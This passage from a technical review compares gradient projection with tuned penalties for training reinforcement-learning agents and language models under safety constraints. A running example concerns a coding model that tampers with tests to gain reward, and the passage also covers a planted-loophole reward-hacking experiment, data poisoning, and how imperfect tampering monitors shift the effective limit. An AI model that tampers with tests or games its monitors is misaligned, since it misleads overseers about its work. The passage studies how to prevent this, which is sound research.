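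The experiments used much smaller policies. Training ran for 1,500 iterations of 100 episodes each in a two-dimensional navigation task, and for 300 iterations of 30 episodes each in a pole-balancing task. The method achieved better reward than constrained policy optimization (CPO), an established safe method. It also stayed within the limit during training, or recovered when it started outside. The best version reused episodes from other policies and clipped the weights that correct for this reuse to between 0.8 and 1.2. The convergence proof assumes unclipped weights, so it does not cover this version.

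### Resolving conflicts between actions

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses gradient surgery to choose which actions to try during training. Its method, COX-Q, learns from stored experience, so the policy that collects data can differ from the one being trained. For a car, the gradients measure how predicted reward and cost would change if it steered or accelerated slightly differently.

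When predicted cost is within the limit, COX-Q explores along the reward gradient. Otherwise, it starts from the penalised direction and finds the nearest direction that neither lowers predicted reward nor raises predicted cost. It then shortens the step if the full step would take predicted cost over the limit.

The driving simulator experiments used one training run per method in each scenario and 2,000 test episodes. CAL is a primal-dual method that estimates safety costs cautiously. ORAC explores more boldly and doesn't limit the safety cost incurred during data collection.

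| Scenario | Method | Test collisions | Test timeouts | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | CAL | 186 | 1 | 1,544 |
| Overtaking | ORAC | 97 | 887 | 3,215 |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | CAL | 23 | 1 | 739 |
| Intersection | ORAC | 18 | 12 | 3,589 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 12 | 0 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | CAL | 36 | 17 | 1,675 |
| T-junction | ORAC | 28 | 86 | 3,837 |
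| T-junction | COX-Q | 21 | 5 | 1,794 |

COX-Q clearly reduced timeouts and training accidents compared with ORAC, but the differences in collisions were small enough to be due to chance. CAL had the fewest training accidents in every scenario.

Resolving gradient conflicts made little difference in robot navigation, where fewer than 10% of early exploration steps involved a conflict. Li, Kooij and Spaan found that the main problem there was cost estimation. Costs were so rare that the learned predictor underestimated them, and policies exceeded the limit early in training.

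### What carries over to language models

The multiplier update, switching and safe gradient flow need only M, g and m, which an engineer using projection already estimates. COX-Q's conflict resolution is harder to apply to language models, because it needs actions that can change by small amounts, and a language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens.

Some of the language-model work also constrains quantities that are easy to measure. *LACONIC* (2026) applies a primal-dual method to response length, which a program can count exactly for every response. Tampering is rare and harder to detect. Suppose the limit is 1% and each batch has 256 responses, so a batch appears to be over the limit when three or more are flagged. If the true rate is exactly 1%, about 47% of batches will appear to be over the limit. If it is 2%, about 11% will still appear to be under. Averaging over many batches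 reduces this noise but delays the signal, which makes a learned multiplier more likely to oscillate.

The monitor's errors also change what the limit means. If it catches a share s of tampered answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others, a true rate p produces a flagged rate of

f + (s − f)p.

If the monitor flags 90% of tampering (s = 0.9) and 1% of honest answers (f = 0.01), a 2% limit on flagged answers allows about 1.1% real tampering. If s falls to 0.5 during training, the same limit allows about 2%. If f rises above 0.02 and s remains above f, no tampering rate can satisfy the limit. A learned multiplier then keeps growing and pushes the model away from the honest answers that the monitor flags. The engineer therefore needs to re-estimate s and f from a random sample of responses during training and adjust the threshold.

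Weighting some failures more heavily than others can make failures less severe, but it can also teach the model to choose the failure with the lower weight. When Li, Kooij and Spaan gave collisions a higher weight than other violations, the car learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding the collision.

Even an accurate limit on average cost allows rare, severe failures. A failure with a cost of 100 that occurs once in 10,000 responses adds 0.01 to the average, the same as a failure with a cost of 1 that occurs once in 100. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) also studies limits on each step of an episode. With high probability, its algorithms keep every policy used during learning within the limits. The algorithms must be given a policy that is strictly inside the limits, along with that policy's costs. The guarantee covers expected cost, so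 a policy that meets it can still occasionally fail badly. It also assumes a finite set of states and actions, and for a language model every partial response would be a separate state.

A separate limit on severe failures is more practical. Mestres and colleagues note that, if the cost is chosen suitably, a limit on its expected total also bounds the probability of ever leaving a safe set. For a language model, the engineer can define a second measure that is 1 for any severe failure and 0 otherwise. Its average is then the probability of a severe failure. Showing with 95% confidence that this probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 responses with no severe failures, or 117 batches of 256. The policy would change too much over that many updates, so the engineer has to run this check on checkpoints.

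## Results from language models trained with projected gradients

Most published experiments on language models test projection on tasks that hardly conflict with safety, so it should reduce task performance very little. Much less evidence comes from reinforcement learning in which misbehaviour increases the reward.

### Fine-tuning on partly poisoned data

In *SafeGrad*, Yi and colleagues studied a service that fine-tunes a model on a customer's examples. Most of the 1,000 examples in each dataset came from an ordinary task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, but 5–25% were harmful requests with answers that complied. Training was supervised, so the model learned to imitate the answers rather than maximise a reward. SafeGrad combines one-sided projection with a restoring term (ρ = 1).

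A classifier checked the trained model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. The table gives the results for film reviews with Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the customer's data, and PTST adds a safety prompt only after training.

| Method | Harmful answers, 5% poisoned | Harmful answers, 25% poisoned | Harmful answers, average | Task accuracy, average |
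|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 49.4% | 94.3% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 37.5% | 22.8% | 94.2% |
| PTST | 3.7% | 19.7% | 11.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 93.7% |

The theory explains why SafeGrad lowered task accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. On clean data, the two loss gradients did not conflict. With a quarter of the data poisoned, the cosine between them was only −0.05, so by the sin²φ formula, projection reduces progress per step by 0.25%.

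The conflict came from the poisoned data rather than the task, since learning to comply with harmful requests does not help a model classify film reviews. Tampering with tests does help a model earn its coding reward, so an engineer should not expect such a small loss in performance there.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 66.2% with SafeGrad and 60.0% with plain fine-tuning. The safety loss penalises drift from the original model, so it may have raised accuracy by protecting maths skills that fine-tuning would otherwise have damaged.

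### How much the projection contributes

SafeGrad's default safety loss uses the KL divergence to measure the model's drift from the original. Yi and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that only trains the model to reproduce the text of safe answers. With 20% of the data poisoned, the share of harmful answers was 54.1% with plain fine-tuning, 11.7% with projection and the simpler loss, and 4.4% with projection and the KL loss.

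The choice of loss matters because projection depends on the quality of the safety gradient, and it matters even more when safety examples are scarce. With ten safety examples and 10% of the data poisoned, projection with the simpler loss left 31.5% of answers harmful, compared with 4.6% for the KL loss.

None of the ablations keeps the KL loss and drops the projection, so the experiments can't separate their effects. The nearest comparison is SafeInstr, which uses safety examples without projection and left 32.7% of answers harmful at the 20% level. SafeInstr mixes about 100 safety examples with 1,000 others, so the safety examples get roughly 9% of the weight in an average update, while SafeGrad gives the safety gradient the same weight as the whole customer batch. Some of the improvement from 32.7% to 11.7% could come from that extra weight.

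The results from varying the restoring term also don't show what projection does by itself, because they don't include ρ = 0. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 100 lowered harmful answers from 4.4% to 3.4% and accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%.

### Reinforcement learning with a planted loophole

Deng and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the coding example. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems with a loophole in the prompts, and measured true reward on problems without the loophole.

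The trusted directions came from a small number of supervised steps on clean data. They limit how each layer's output can change, but not which inputs trigger a change. The model can therefore still learn a shortcut that changes outputs in trusted directions in response to new inputs.

| Method | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
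| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization, the approach in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalises large gradients. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for flat regions of the loss. Both delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

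The two-epoch figures make the higher ranks look safer than they are. With ordinary training, the model was exploiting the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps. At ranks 5 and 10 it started exploiting the loophole at about step 200, and at rank 1 it did not reach almost full exploitation within 400 steps. The reported batch settings imply about 95 steps per epoch, so the two-epoch scores come from around step 190, just before exploitation began at the higher ranks. Training at those ranks therefore delayed exploitation by roughly a factor of four.

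Projection did not visibly hurt task performance, since its peak true rewards were slightly above that of ordinary training. But ordinary training is a weak baseline here because hacking ruined it so early. A run on the same problems without the loophole would show how much learning of the intended task projection prevents. The table's differences in true reward between ranks could easily be noise, because with 1,498 test problems each score has a standard error of about 0.013.

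The singular-value weights shrink updates only at higher ranks, so a lower effective learning rate can't explain why rank 1 delayed the shortcut longest. However, rank 1 discards all but one output direction in each matrix, and almost any restriction that severe might do the same. Training in a random subspace of the same rank would test this. Deng and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and their workshop paper covers only one model and one loophole. The paper also gives no direct evidence about removing a known bad direction, because the method never estimates one.

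### Protecting one of two training signals

*CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested projection on agents that learn from both the usual task reward and a "teacher", a copy of the model that receives extra written advice and scores each token the agent produces. Training on the teacher's scores is called distillation, and a weight λ controls its strength. CORD leaves one gradient intact, projects the other when they conflict, and adds the two. If the intact gradient came from a safety loss, the method would be one-sided projection with a restoring term.

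The main experiments protected the task reward. They added CORD to three existing training recipes for Qwen2.5-3B and measured success on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Recipe | ALFWorld, plain sum | ALFWorld, CORD | WebShop, plain sum | WebShop, CORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-SD | 76.4% | 77.9% | 55.8% | 59.4% |
| GRPO+OPSD | 65.0% | 80.9% | 64.8% | 64.5% |
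| SDAR | 73.8% | 77.7% | 60.7% | 64.6% |

Two of these recipes raised a 7-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld score by 7.5 and 7.9 points. On WebShop, however, one raised its score by 2.9 points and the other lowered it by 1.8.

Projection may not have caused all of these gains. Every result in the table comes from a single training run. After correction for 27 comparisons, only two of the six changes are statistically significant, the 15.9-point gain on ALFWorld and the 3.6-point gain on WebShop. The significance tests account for randomness in running the finished model, but not for differences between training runs.

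The gradient measurements give another reason for doubt. In one WebShop run, 48.2% of 2,741 gradient pairs conflicted, slightly below the 50% expected if the gradients were unrelated. In ALFWorld runs with SDAR's loss and λ, the distillation gradient was typically only about 1% as long as the reward gradient, so projecting it could change the update by at most about 1%. Such a small change could still have a systematic effect over many steps, but showing this would require several training seeds.

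Protecting the distillation gradient is closer to training with safety constraints, because the projection then edits the reward gradient. Yu, Wang and colleagues compared the options on WebShop with the Skill-SD loss.

| Rule | Success, λ = 0.001 | Success, λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 55.8% | 56.8% |
| Protect reward, project on conflict | 59.4% | 61.9% |
| Protect reward, always project | 62.7% | 61.3% |
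| Protect distillation, project on conflict | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Protect distillation, always project | 38.9% | 62.1% |
| PCGrad | 63.1% | 58.9% |

Always projecting removes the part of the reward gradient that lies along the distillation gradient, even when the two agree, and with λ = 0.001 distillation restores very little of it. This plausibly explains the fall to 38.9%, but the same rule gave 62.1% with λ = 0.005, so an unlucky run may also have contributed. In practice, the conflict test is worth keeping.

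Editing the reward gradient only when it conflicts with the distillation gradient can also hurt performance. In short continuation runs on ALFWorld with large batches, protecting distillation in this way lowered the success rate from 61.8% to 55.9% (95% interval for the change: −11.1 to −1.0 points). With batches half that size, the success rate was 59.1% without protection and 61.0% with it.

Computing the extra gradient made the policy update take about 1.8 times as long, but a whole training iteration took only about 20% longer by their estimate, because most of the time is spent on other work such as generating responses.

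Other training methods edit gradients in similar ways. *CGL* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, projects a supervised gradient when it conflicts with the GRPO gradient. *ACE-SQL* (2026) applies PCGrad to a model that learns both to retrieve relevant database columns and to write queries, and finds frequent gradient conflicts throughout training.

Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models*, argue that GRPO's gradients are too noisy for full projection. They study the conflict between the reward gradient and the gradient of a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model. Their method keeps more of the conflicting component when the reward gradient is precise and less when it is noisy. They report smoother training and better reasoning.

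This soft projection would be risky as a safety constraint. A loophole that earns reward every time produces a consistent reward gradient, and the method would let more of the harmful component through because the gradient is consistent.

### Training for helpfulness and harmlessness together

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats helpfulness and harmlessness as two objectives with weights w₁ and w₂ that the user chooses. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses labelled by which is better, so training uses no reward score and the model generates no new responses. Its method, RACO, is a version of CAGrad centred on the weighted gradient w₁g₁ + w₂g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are here the gradients of the two losses.

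Ordinary CAGrad tended to over-correct. When the user weighted two objectives at 0.8 and 0.2, it put most of its correction on the second. RACO caps each objective's correction weight at the user's weight for that objective. If CAGrad chose correction weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the cap would reduce the second to 0.2. Only the ratio of the correction weights affects the correction's direction, so the second objective's share would fall from 90% to 67%.

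Chen, Li and colleagues prove that, with a correction radius c below 1 and a small enough learning rate, any limit point of RACO's training is a stationary point of the weighted loss. Plain weighted training has the same stopping condition, so any advantage for RACO must come from the path it takes, from stopping before convergence, or from reaching a different stationary point.

The safety experiments trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B on pairs labelled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. RACO generally gave a better trade-off between the two than plain weighting or AMoPO. When harmlessness had a high weight, RACO's models were slightly less harmless than the alternatives but much more helpful. That trade-off may suit a general assistant, but it is wrong for a safety constraint that should take priority over helpfulness.

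GPT-5.1 also compared the responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first. RACO won 43% to 79% of the time, depending on the model, weights and competing method. The percentages are consistent with 166 comparisons each, which would give a standard error of about 4 points, so nearly half of the win rates are too close to 50% to show that either method was better.

In a summarisation experiment, conflict handling could not raise the combined score on pairs where the two objectives, quality and brevity, favoured different summaries. They did so in 60% of the training pairs, where the better summary was also the longer one. For each pair, the evaluation scored each objective from 0 to 1 by how strongly the model preferred the summary that objective favoured. When the objectives disagreed, the two scores had to add up to 1, so a gain on one was an equal loss on the other. RACO improved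 both average scores, but the combined gain had to come from pairs where the objectives agreed.

### Projecting the safety gradient instead

Safety training can make a model worse at other things, a side effect known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reverses the priority by editing the safety gradient to protect general ability. This may limit how much safety the training can add.

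The NSPO method works on activations. Let W be a weight matrix and K a matrix whose columns are the inputs to W on 1,000 samples of common-sense, maths and coding data. An update Δ with ΔK = 0 leaves the layer's output on those samples unchanged, since (W + Δ)K = WK. If every trained matrix meets this condition, each layer passes the same values to the next, and the model's predictions on the samples stay exactly the same. Unlike the guarantee from g'·m = 0, this one holds for steps of any size. But real activations spread at least slightly into nearly every direction, so NSPO treats directions with very small eigenvalues as empty, which makes the protection approximate.

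Niu and colleagues used GRPO with a safety classifier as the reward. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful responses fell from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench and from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests. Scores on maths, coding and general knowledge improved or fell by no more than about half a point. Llama-3-8B became similarly safe but lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

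Unlike SafeGrad, NSPO includes an ablation that removes projection. Without projection or a KL penalty, the same GRPO training made the models safe but reduced their general ability. Adding a KL penalty preserved ability but gave up much of the safety gain, while projection kept most of both. These are the best results so far for projection itself, but the comparison used only one penalty strength, and none of the seven general benchmarks specifically tests whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests that look risky.

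The number of general samples still has to be tuned. Raising it from 500 to 2,000 improved general ability but reduced safety, because more samples leave fewer directions free for the safety update.

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use gradients instead of activations to protect the model's abilities. They compute one gradient on helpfulness data and another on truthfulness data, then remove both directions from the safety gradient. They trained with supervised learning, DPO, or the two in sequence, none of which samples from the policy.

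The main measure is the average relative change over ten benchmarks. For the two-stage training, projection raised it from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of that improvement comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which both original models scored below 4%. On Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 0.5% without projection and 3.0% with it. This small absolute difference accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained. On Llama, SimpleQA contributed more than the entire gain.

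Sun and colleagues advise reading the individual benchmarks for this reason, and those give a more mixed picture:

- Qwen's score for following instructions was 64.0% with projection and 51.9% without, compared with 64.3% before safety training. Its safety scores changed little.
- Llama's instruction-following score was 57.7% with projection and 43.3% without, but one of its safety scores, on WildChat, was only 45.8% instead of 59.4%.

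The protected directions also went out of date. In DPO training on Qwen, recomputing them every five steps gave a SimpleQA score of 3.4%, and every ten steps gave 2.9%. Directions computed once at the start gave 1.5%, no better than the 1.6% without projection.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of how fine-tuning can move a model in the few directions that matter for safety. Even if the model starts out perfectly aligned and the gradient initially has no component in those directions, curvature can create one that grows in proportion to training time t. The distance moved in those directions then grows as t². The loss of alignment grows with the square of that distance, or t⁴, so doubling a short training run would multiply the loss of alignment by 16.

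Springer and colleagues conclude that projection and similar first-order defences address only the start of training. Their theorem covers training without projection, so it shows only that checking the gradients once at the start is not enough. If an engineer removes the sensitive directions from every step, the model can't drift along them, although those directions may change as the model learns.

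## Comparing projection with a tuned penalty

The language-model experiments do not show whether an ordinary penalty would have worked as well as projection. Multi-task learning researchers have debated nearly the same question since 2020, comparing gradient surgery with training on a weighted sum of the losses.

### The case for gradient surgery

Yu and colleagues expect PCGrad to help when gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and curvature is high. They support this with a theorem about a single step. For the losses −R and M, plain training steps along g − m. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the summed loss's gradient, ℓ a lower bound on the curvature along the plain step, and

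ξ = sin²φ |g + m|² / |g − m|²,

which is the squared length of PCGrad's step divided by that of the plain step. The theorem guarantees that PCGrad's step ends at a summed loss no higher than the plain step's if:

- cos φ is at least 2|g||m| / (|g|² + |m|²);
- ℓ is greater than ξL;
- the learning rate η is at least 2/(ℓ − ξL).

The first condition requires g and m to differ in length as well as conflict, because the threshold is 1 when they are equally long. The second requires high curvature along the plain step and a PCGrad step shorter than the plain one.

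The third condition makes the result much weaker than it looks. At a learning rate of 2/ℓ or more, the plain step overshoots the minimum so far that the summed loss doesn't fall. For example, let g have length 10, m length 1, and their cosine be 0.8, with a curvature of 1 in every direction. The theorem then applies once η reaches about 3.96. At η = 4, the plain step raises the summed loss by 340 and PCGrad raises it by 192. PCGrad ends with the lower loss, but at η = 1 the plain step would have gone straight to the minimum.

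For short steps, no direction lowers the summed loss faster per unit length than the plain gradient. PCGrad's convergence theorem assumes a learning rate of at most 1/L, so no learning rate satisfies both that theorem and PCGrad's other one.

Projection could still help in practice. A real run uses one learning-rate schedule on a loss landscape that keeps changing, so some steps will overshoot, and projection could shorten them. Yu and colleagues measured the first 100 iterations of training on two robot tasks. Curvature stayed positive and rose, and the condition on conflict and length held for most of the conflicting steps until the model began to learn the second task. They checked the conditions on conflict, length and curvature, but not the one on the learning rate.

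Yu and colleagues' experimental results were more impressive than their theorem. They tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with a 10-task version and a 50-task version. PCGrad solved all 10 tasks in the first and about 70% in the second, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half in each. They report a gain of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. Training a separate model for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the 10-task version and 15 million more on the 50-task version.

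PCGrad also helped in image classification. When CIFAR-100 was split into 20 tasks, adding PCGrad to an existing multi-task architecture raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

### Failures to replicate

In 2022, Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad, MGDA and several other specialised optimizers with the plain sum, in which every task has a weight of 1. They gave all methods the same pipeline and the usual tools of single-task training, such as dropout, weight decay and early stopping. The image benchmarks were:

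- Multi-MNIST, in which a model reads two overlapping digits;
- CelebA, in which it predicts 40 attributes of a face;
- Cityscapes, in which it labels the parts of a street scene and estimates depth.

No method reliably beat the plain sum on any of them.

The same thing happened on Meta-World. Kurin and colleagues used a larger store of past experience, regularised the policy and normalised the rewards. An earlier implementation had normalised each reward before storing it, so similar events could have very different stored rewards. Kurin and colleagues instead stored the raw rewards and normalised them only when sampling a batch. With these changes, the plain sum matched PCGrad on 10 tasks. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher.

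They attribute the low baseline in the PCGrad paper to missing reward normalization. If that is right, much of the 30-point gain came from correcting differences in reward scale, which normalization does directly and with far less computation.

A plain run on the 50-task benchmark took about 15 hours, while PCGrad took more than a week. At least eleven plain runs would fit in the time of one PCGrad run, enough for a decent search over weights and learning rates. But this ratio depends on the number of tasks, and a safety constraint adds only one gradient. At the 20% overhead of the CORD experiments, six penalty runs would take about as much compute as five projection runs, so saving compute is a much weaker reason to tune a penalty instead of using projection.

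In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared specialised optimizers with a baseline whose task weights they tuned. They trained small models to translate from English into French and one other language. For each language pair, they trained 54 baseline models, covering every combination of nine language mixtures and six learning rates, and plotted the best trade-offs as a curve. They also tuned the learning rate for the specialised optimizers, using the same batch size and number of steps.

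With Chinese or German as the second language, every specialised optimizer gave results on the same curve as plain training. Romanian was different because it had only 610,000 training examples, against 41 million for French. A mixture of about 30% Romanian and 70% French gave the best test results in both languages. The specialised optimizers settled near equal weights and did clearly worse.

On Cityscapes, tuned weights outperformed equal weights. The segmentation loss was about ten times the depth loss, and most of the best models gave segmentation a weight below 0.2. Equal weights are therefore not always a strong baseline, even though they performed well in Kurin and colleagues' tests.

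The CelebA results show how easily a small gain can appear from nowhere. The table gives average error rates.

| Source | Sum of losses | PCGrad | MGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | not reported | 8.69% | 8.95% |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.1% | 9.07% | 9.78% |
| Xin and colleagues, test data | 9.23% | 9.35% | 9.53% |
| Xin and colleagues, validation data | 8.73% | 8.89% | 9.24% |

Results differ more between validation and test data than between PCGrad and the plain sum. Xin and colleagues suspect that many published results come from validation data. Validation results look better because researchers use the same data to decide when to stop training.

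Tuning matters even more. Xin and colleagues simulated researchers who try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The standard deviation of results across choices of those three rates was six to seven times the standard deviation across random seeds. Running a badly tuned baseline with more seeds would not reveal the poor tuning.

Computing separate gradients also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues used the same time to train a model with four times as many layers instead, and it did better at every trade-off. But they tested only supervised learning and left reinforcement learning as an open question.

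### Why a weighted sum does so well

Part of the explanation is that PCGrad is itself a weighted sum. During a conflict, its step is

g' − m' = (1 + g·m/|g|²) g − (1 + g·m/|m|²) m.

Kurin and colleagues prove a more general version for any number of tasks. Dividing the second bracket by the first gives PCGrad's penalty weight at that moment. In the worked example, starting from (1, 0), this weight begins at 1.33 and ends at 1.41. A fixed penalty of 1.41 reaches the same end point without projection.

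Xin and colleagues tracked the equivalent weights for PCGrad, MGDA and two other methods in their translation runs. In most runs the weights barely changed, so these dynamic methods behaved much like fixed weights.

This doesn't have to happen. In the coding example, one-sided projection starts by subtracting about 3.9 times m and stops once the conflict ends. A fixed penalty of 3.9 would keep reducing tampering after that point, so it is better here for an engineer with an accurate monitor.

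Kurin and colleagues also suggest that surgery works as implicit regularisation. When they removed dropout and weight decay from the CelebA runs, the specialised optimizers overfitted later than the plain sum, much as they would have with a weight penalty. Early stopping was enough for the plain sum to match them. The extra stopping points discussed earlier would have a regularising effect, and with more than two tasks PCGrad's random ordering also adds noise.

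The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The specialised optimizers did badly in the Romanian experiment, where regularisation mattered most. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) confirmed that these methods can stop training early on some tasks, but those were not consistently the tasks that improved.

Mueller and colleagues also tested the idea behind gradient surgery, that conflict hurts the final model. They trained each of a few target tasks from CIFAR-100 alongside different sets of other tasks, for a total of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks. They measured conflict as the cosine between the target task's gradient and the summed gradient, averaged over 200 batches. Runs with more conflict tended to have sharper minima, noisier gradients and other signs of optimization trouble, but conflict had almost no correlation with test accuracy.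 For the task of distinguishing kinds of fish, accuracy was highest when the model trained on it alongside the tasks that conflicted with it most.

Mueller and colleagues' finding applies only in part here, because the engineer with the tampering model wants to avoid conflict for its own sake, not to improve accuracy on new data. The finding is relevant to the later question of whether a model that avoided conflict in training also behaves well on new prompts. There is no reason to assume from the gradients alone that it does.

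### Later evidence

Work since 2024 has made the evidence less one-sided, though mostly by improving the weighted sum. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) asked what good fixed weights have in common. Across 19 sets of weights on Cityscapes, the better sets produced task gradients of similar length and a gradient matrix with a low condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value). The angle between gradients was not a useful guide to good weights, and changing the weights cannot alter that angle for given model parameters.

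*AutoScale* avoids a search over many runs by using the first part of training to find weights that balance such a measure, then fixing them for the rest of the run. Among the baselines on a three-task version of Cityscapes, equal weights did 10.6% worse on average than separate models, while the best of 20 searched weightings did 1.4% better.

However, balancing gradient lengths is the wrong goal for a safety constraint. In the early coding policy, g is about five times as long as m, so a penalty of about 5 would balance them. If tampering fell from 10% to 0.1% and wrong programs took its place, the balancing penalty would be almost 300. The penalty would be that large just because the model rarely misbehaved, and every false alarm would then take away a great deal of reward.

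The best case for projection comes from robotics. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) modified PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their method, GCR-PPO, computes a separate gradient for each term in the reward and gives the main task priority. When the gradient of a term that discourages jerky or wasteful movement conflicts with the task, GCR-PPO removes the conflicting part. It uses standard PCGrad for conflicts among the task terms or among the movement terms.

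The comparison used ten seeds on each of 13 robot tasks, with the entropy coefficient, which controls exploration, tuned separately for each method. GCR-PPO's reward was 4.6% higher on average, measured as the difference divided by the mean of the two scores. It did better on 10 of the 13 tasks, with significant gains on four and a significant loss on one. Gains tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicts (rank correlation 0.74).

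Two tasks account for most of that average, and the other eleven average only 0.6%. Including two custom tasks raises the overall gain to 9.5%, but more than half of that comes from one task, in which a humanoid has to run in a particular style.

The ablation is more informative for someone choosing a rule:

| Version | 13 standard tasks | Humanoid running | Humanoid throwing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objectives treated alike | +4.8% | +30.5% | −65.0% |
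| Main task has priority | +4.6% | +79.7% | +2.6% |

Priority made a large difference on the custom tasks but none on the standard ones, which fits the earlier argument for one-sided projection. But GCR-PPO protects the task and edits the terms that keep movement under control, and a safety constraint needs the opposite order. In the coding example, GCR-PPO's order would protect the reward for passing tests and weaken the push against tampering.

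Munn and colleagues also left the reward weights fixed, so a tuned weighting might have done as well as projection. Projection made training up to 54% slower, and they could have used that extra time for some of the tuning.

Recent fine-tuning results for language models have the same gap. Hoang and colleagues trained four models on eight languages with bucket-level versions of PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad. All three raised average scores on those languages by 0.8 to 1.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning on a balanced mix. Their average scores were always within 0.7 points of each other, though the three rules treat conflicts quite differently.

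The baselines did not include a sweep of language weights. For both Qwen models, balanced fine-tuning also left the average below the original model's. Gradient surgery may therefore have helped partly by changing the model's parameters less, which a lower learning rate could also do.

*Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) introduces MOSEL, a method that makes the search for weights much faster. MOSEL feeds the weights into the model as an extra input and draws new ones at random for each batch. After a single training run, the user can choose any trade-off by changing that input. On CelebA, this run took the same time as training with equal weights. Five PCGrad runs, one for each of five trade-offs, took 9.8 times as long in total, or about twice as long per run.

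Celik and colleagues distinguish strong conflicts, such as fairness against accuracy, from the weak conflicts typical of multi-task learning. MOSEL, which trains on weighted combinations of the losses, produced a wide range of trade-offs under strong conflict. Under weak conflict, it matched or beat most specialised methods on three two-task image benchmarks. These results therefore support scalarization rather than gradient surgery.

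A version of MOSEL for reward hacking would need care, because covering the whole range of penalties would mean training on some batches with almost no penalty, where the model could learn to tamper. If it did, the same network would contain both the tampering skill and the safe behaviour, and someone could switch between them by changing an input.

### When safety takes priority

Most of the benchmarks above score methods on average performance. A safety objective that takes priority differs from them in several ways, not all of which favour projection.

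In the coding task, there may be no lasting trade-off between reward and honesty. A correct program earns the same 3.5 as a tampered one, so the best honest model gives up no reward. Any penalty large enough to make tampering a bad choice will steer training towards honest programs, and its exact size hardly matters. But when more helpfulness means less harmlessness, each penalty weight produces a different model, and the engineer has to choose among them.

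How large is large enough? Suppose the monitor catches a share s of tampered answers and wrongly flags a share f of all others. With penalty λ, a tampered answer earns 3.5 − λs on average, and a wrong program that compiles earns 0.5 − λf. Tampering becomes the worse choice when

λ > 3/(s − f).

The penalty must exceed 3 with a perfect monitor, and 3.75 with a monitor that has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Correct programs still receive 3 more reward than wrong ones, because false alarms reduce the reward for both equally.

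A monitor that singles out correct programs is more dangerous, and a penalty handles it clearly better than projection does. With the earlier monitor, which catches all tampering but also flags half of the correct programs, one-sided projection stalled with at most 30% of answers correct. With a penalty of 4, the average reward is 1.5 for a correct program, 0.5 for a wrong one and −0.5 for a tampered one. Training can therefore move towards all-correct programs, although the monitor still flags half of them.

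Giving absolute priority to a faulty measure of safety does not give absolute priority to safety itself. With the penalty, strong evidence of reward can outweigh weak evidence of misbehaviour. The penalty still has to be in the right range, because above 6 a correct program would be worth less than a wrong one.

Projection has an advantage when the set of achievable trade-offs has a dent in it. Suppose training can produce only three models:

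| Model | Problems solved | Tampering rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% |
| B | 70% | 6% |
| C | 90% | 10% |

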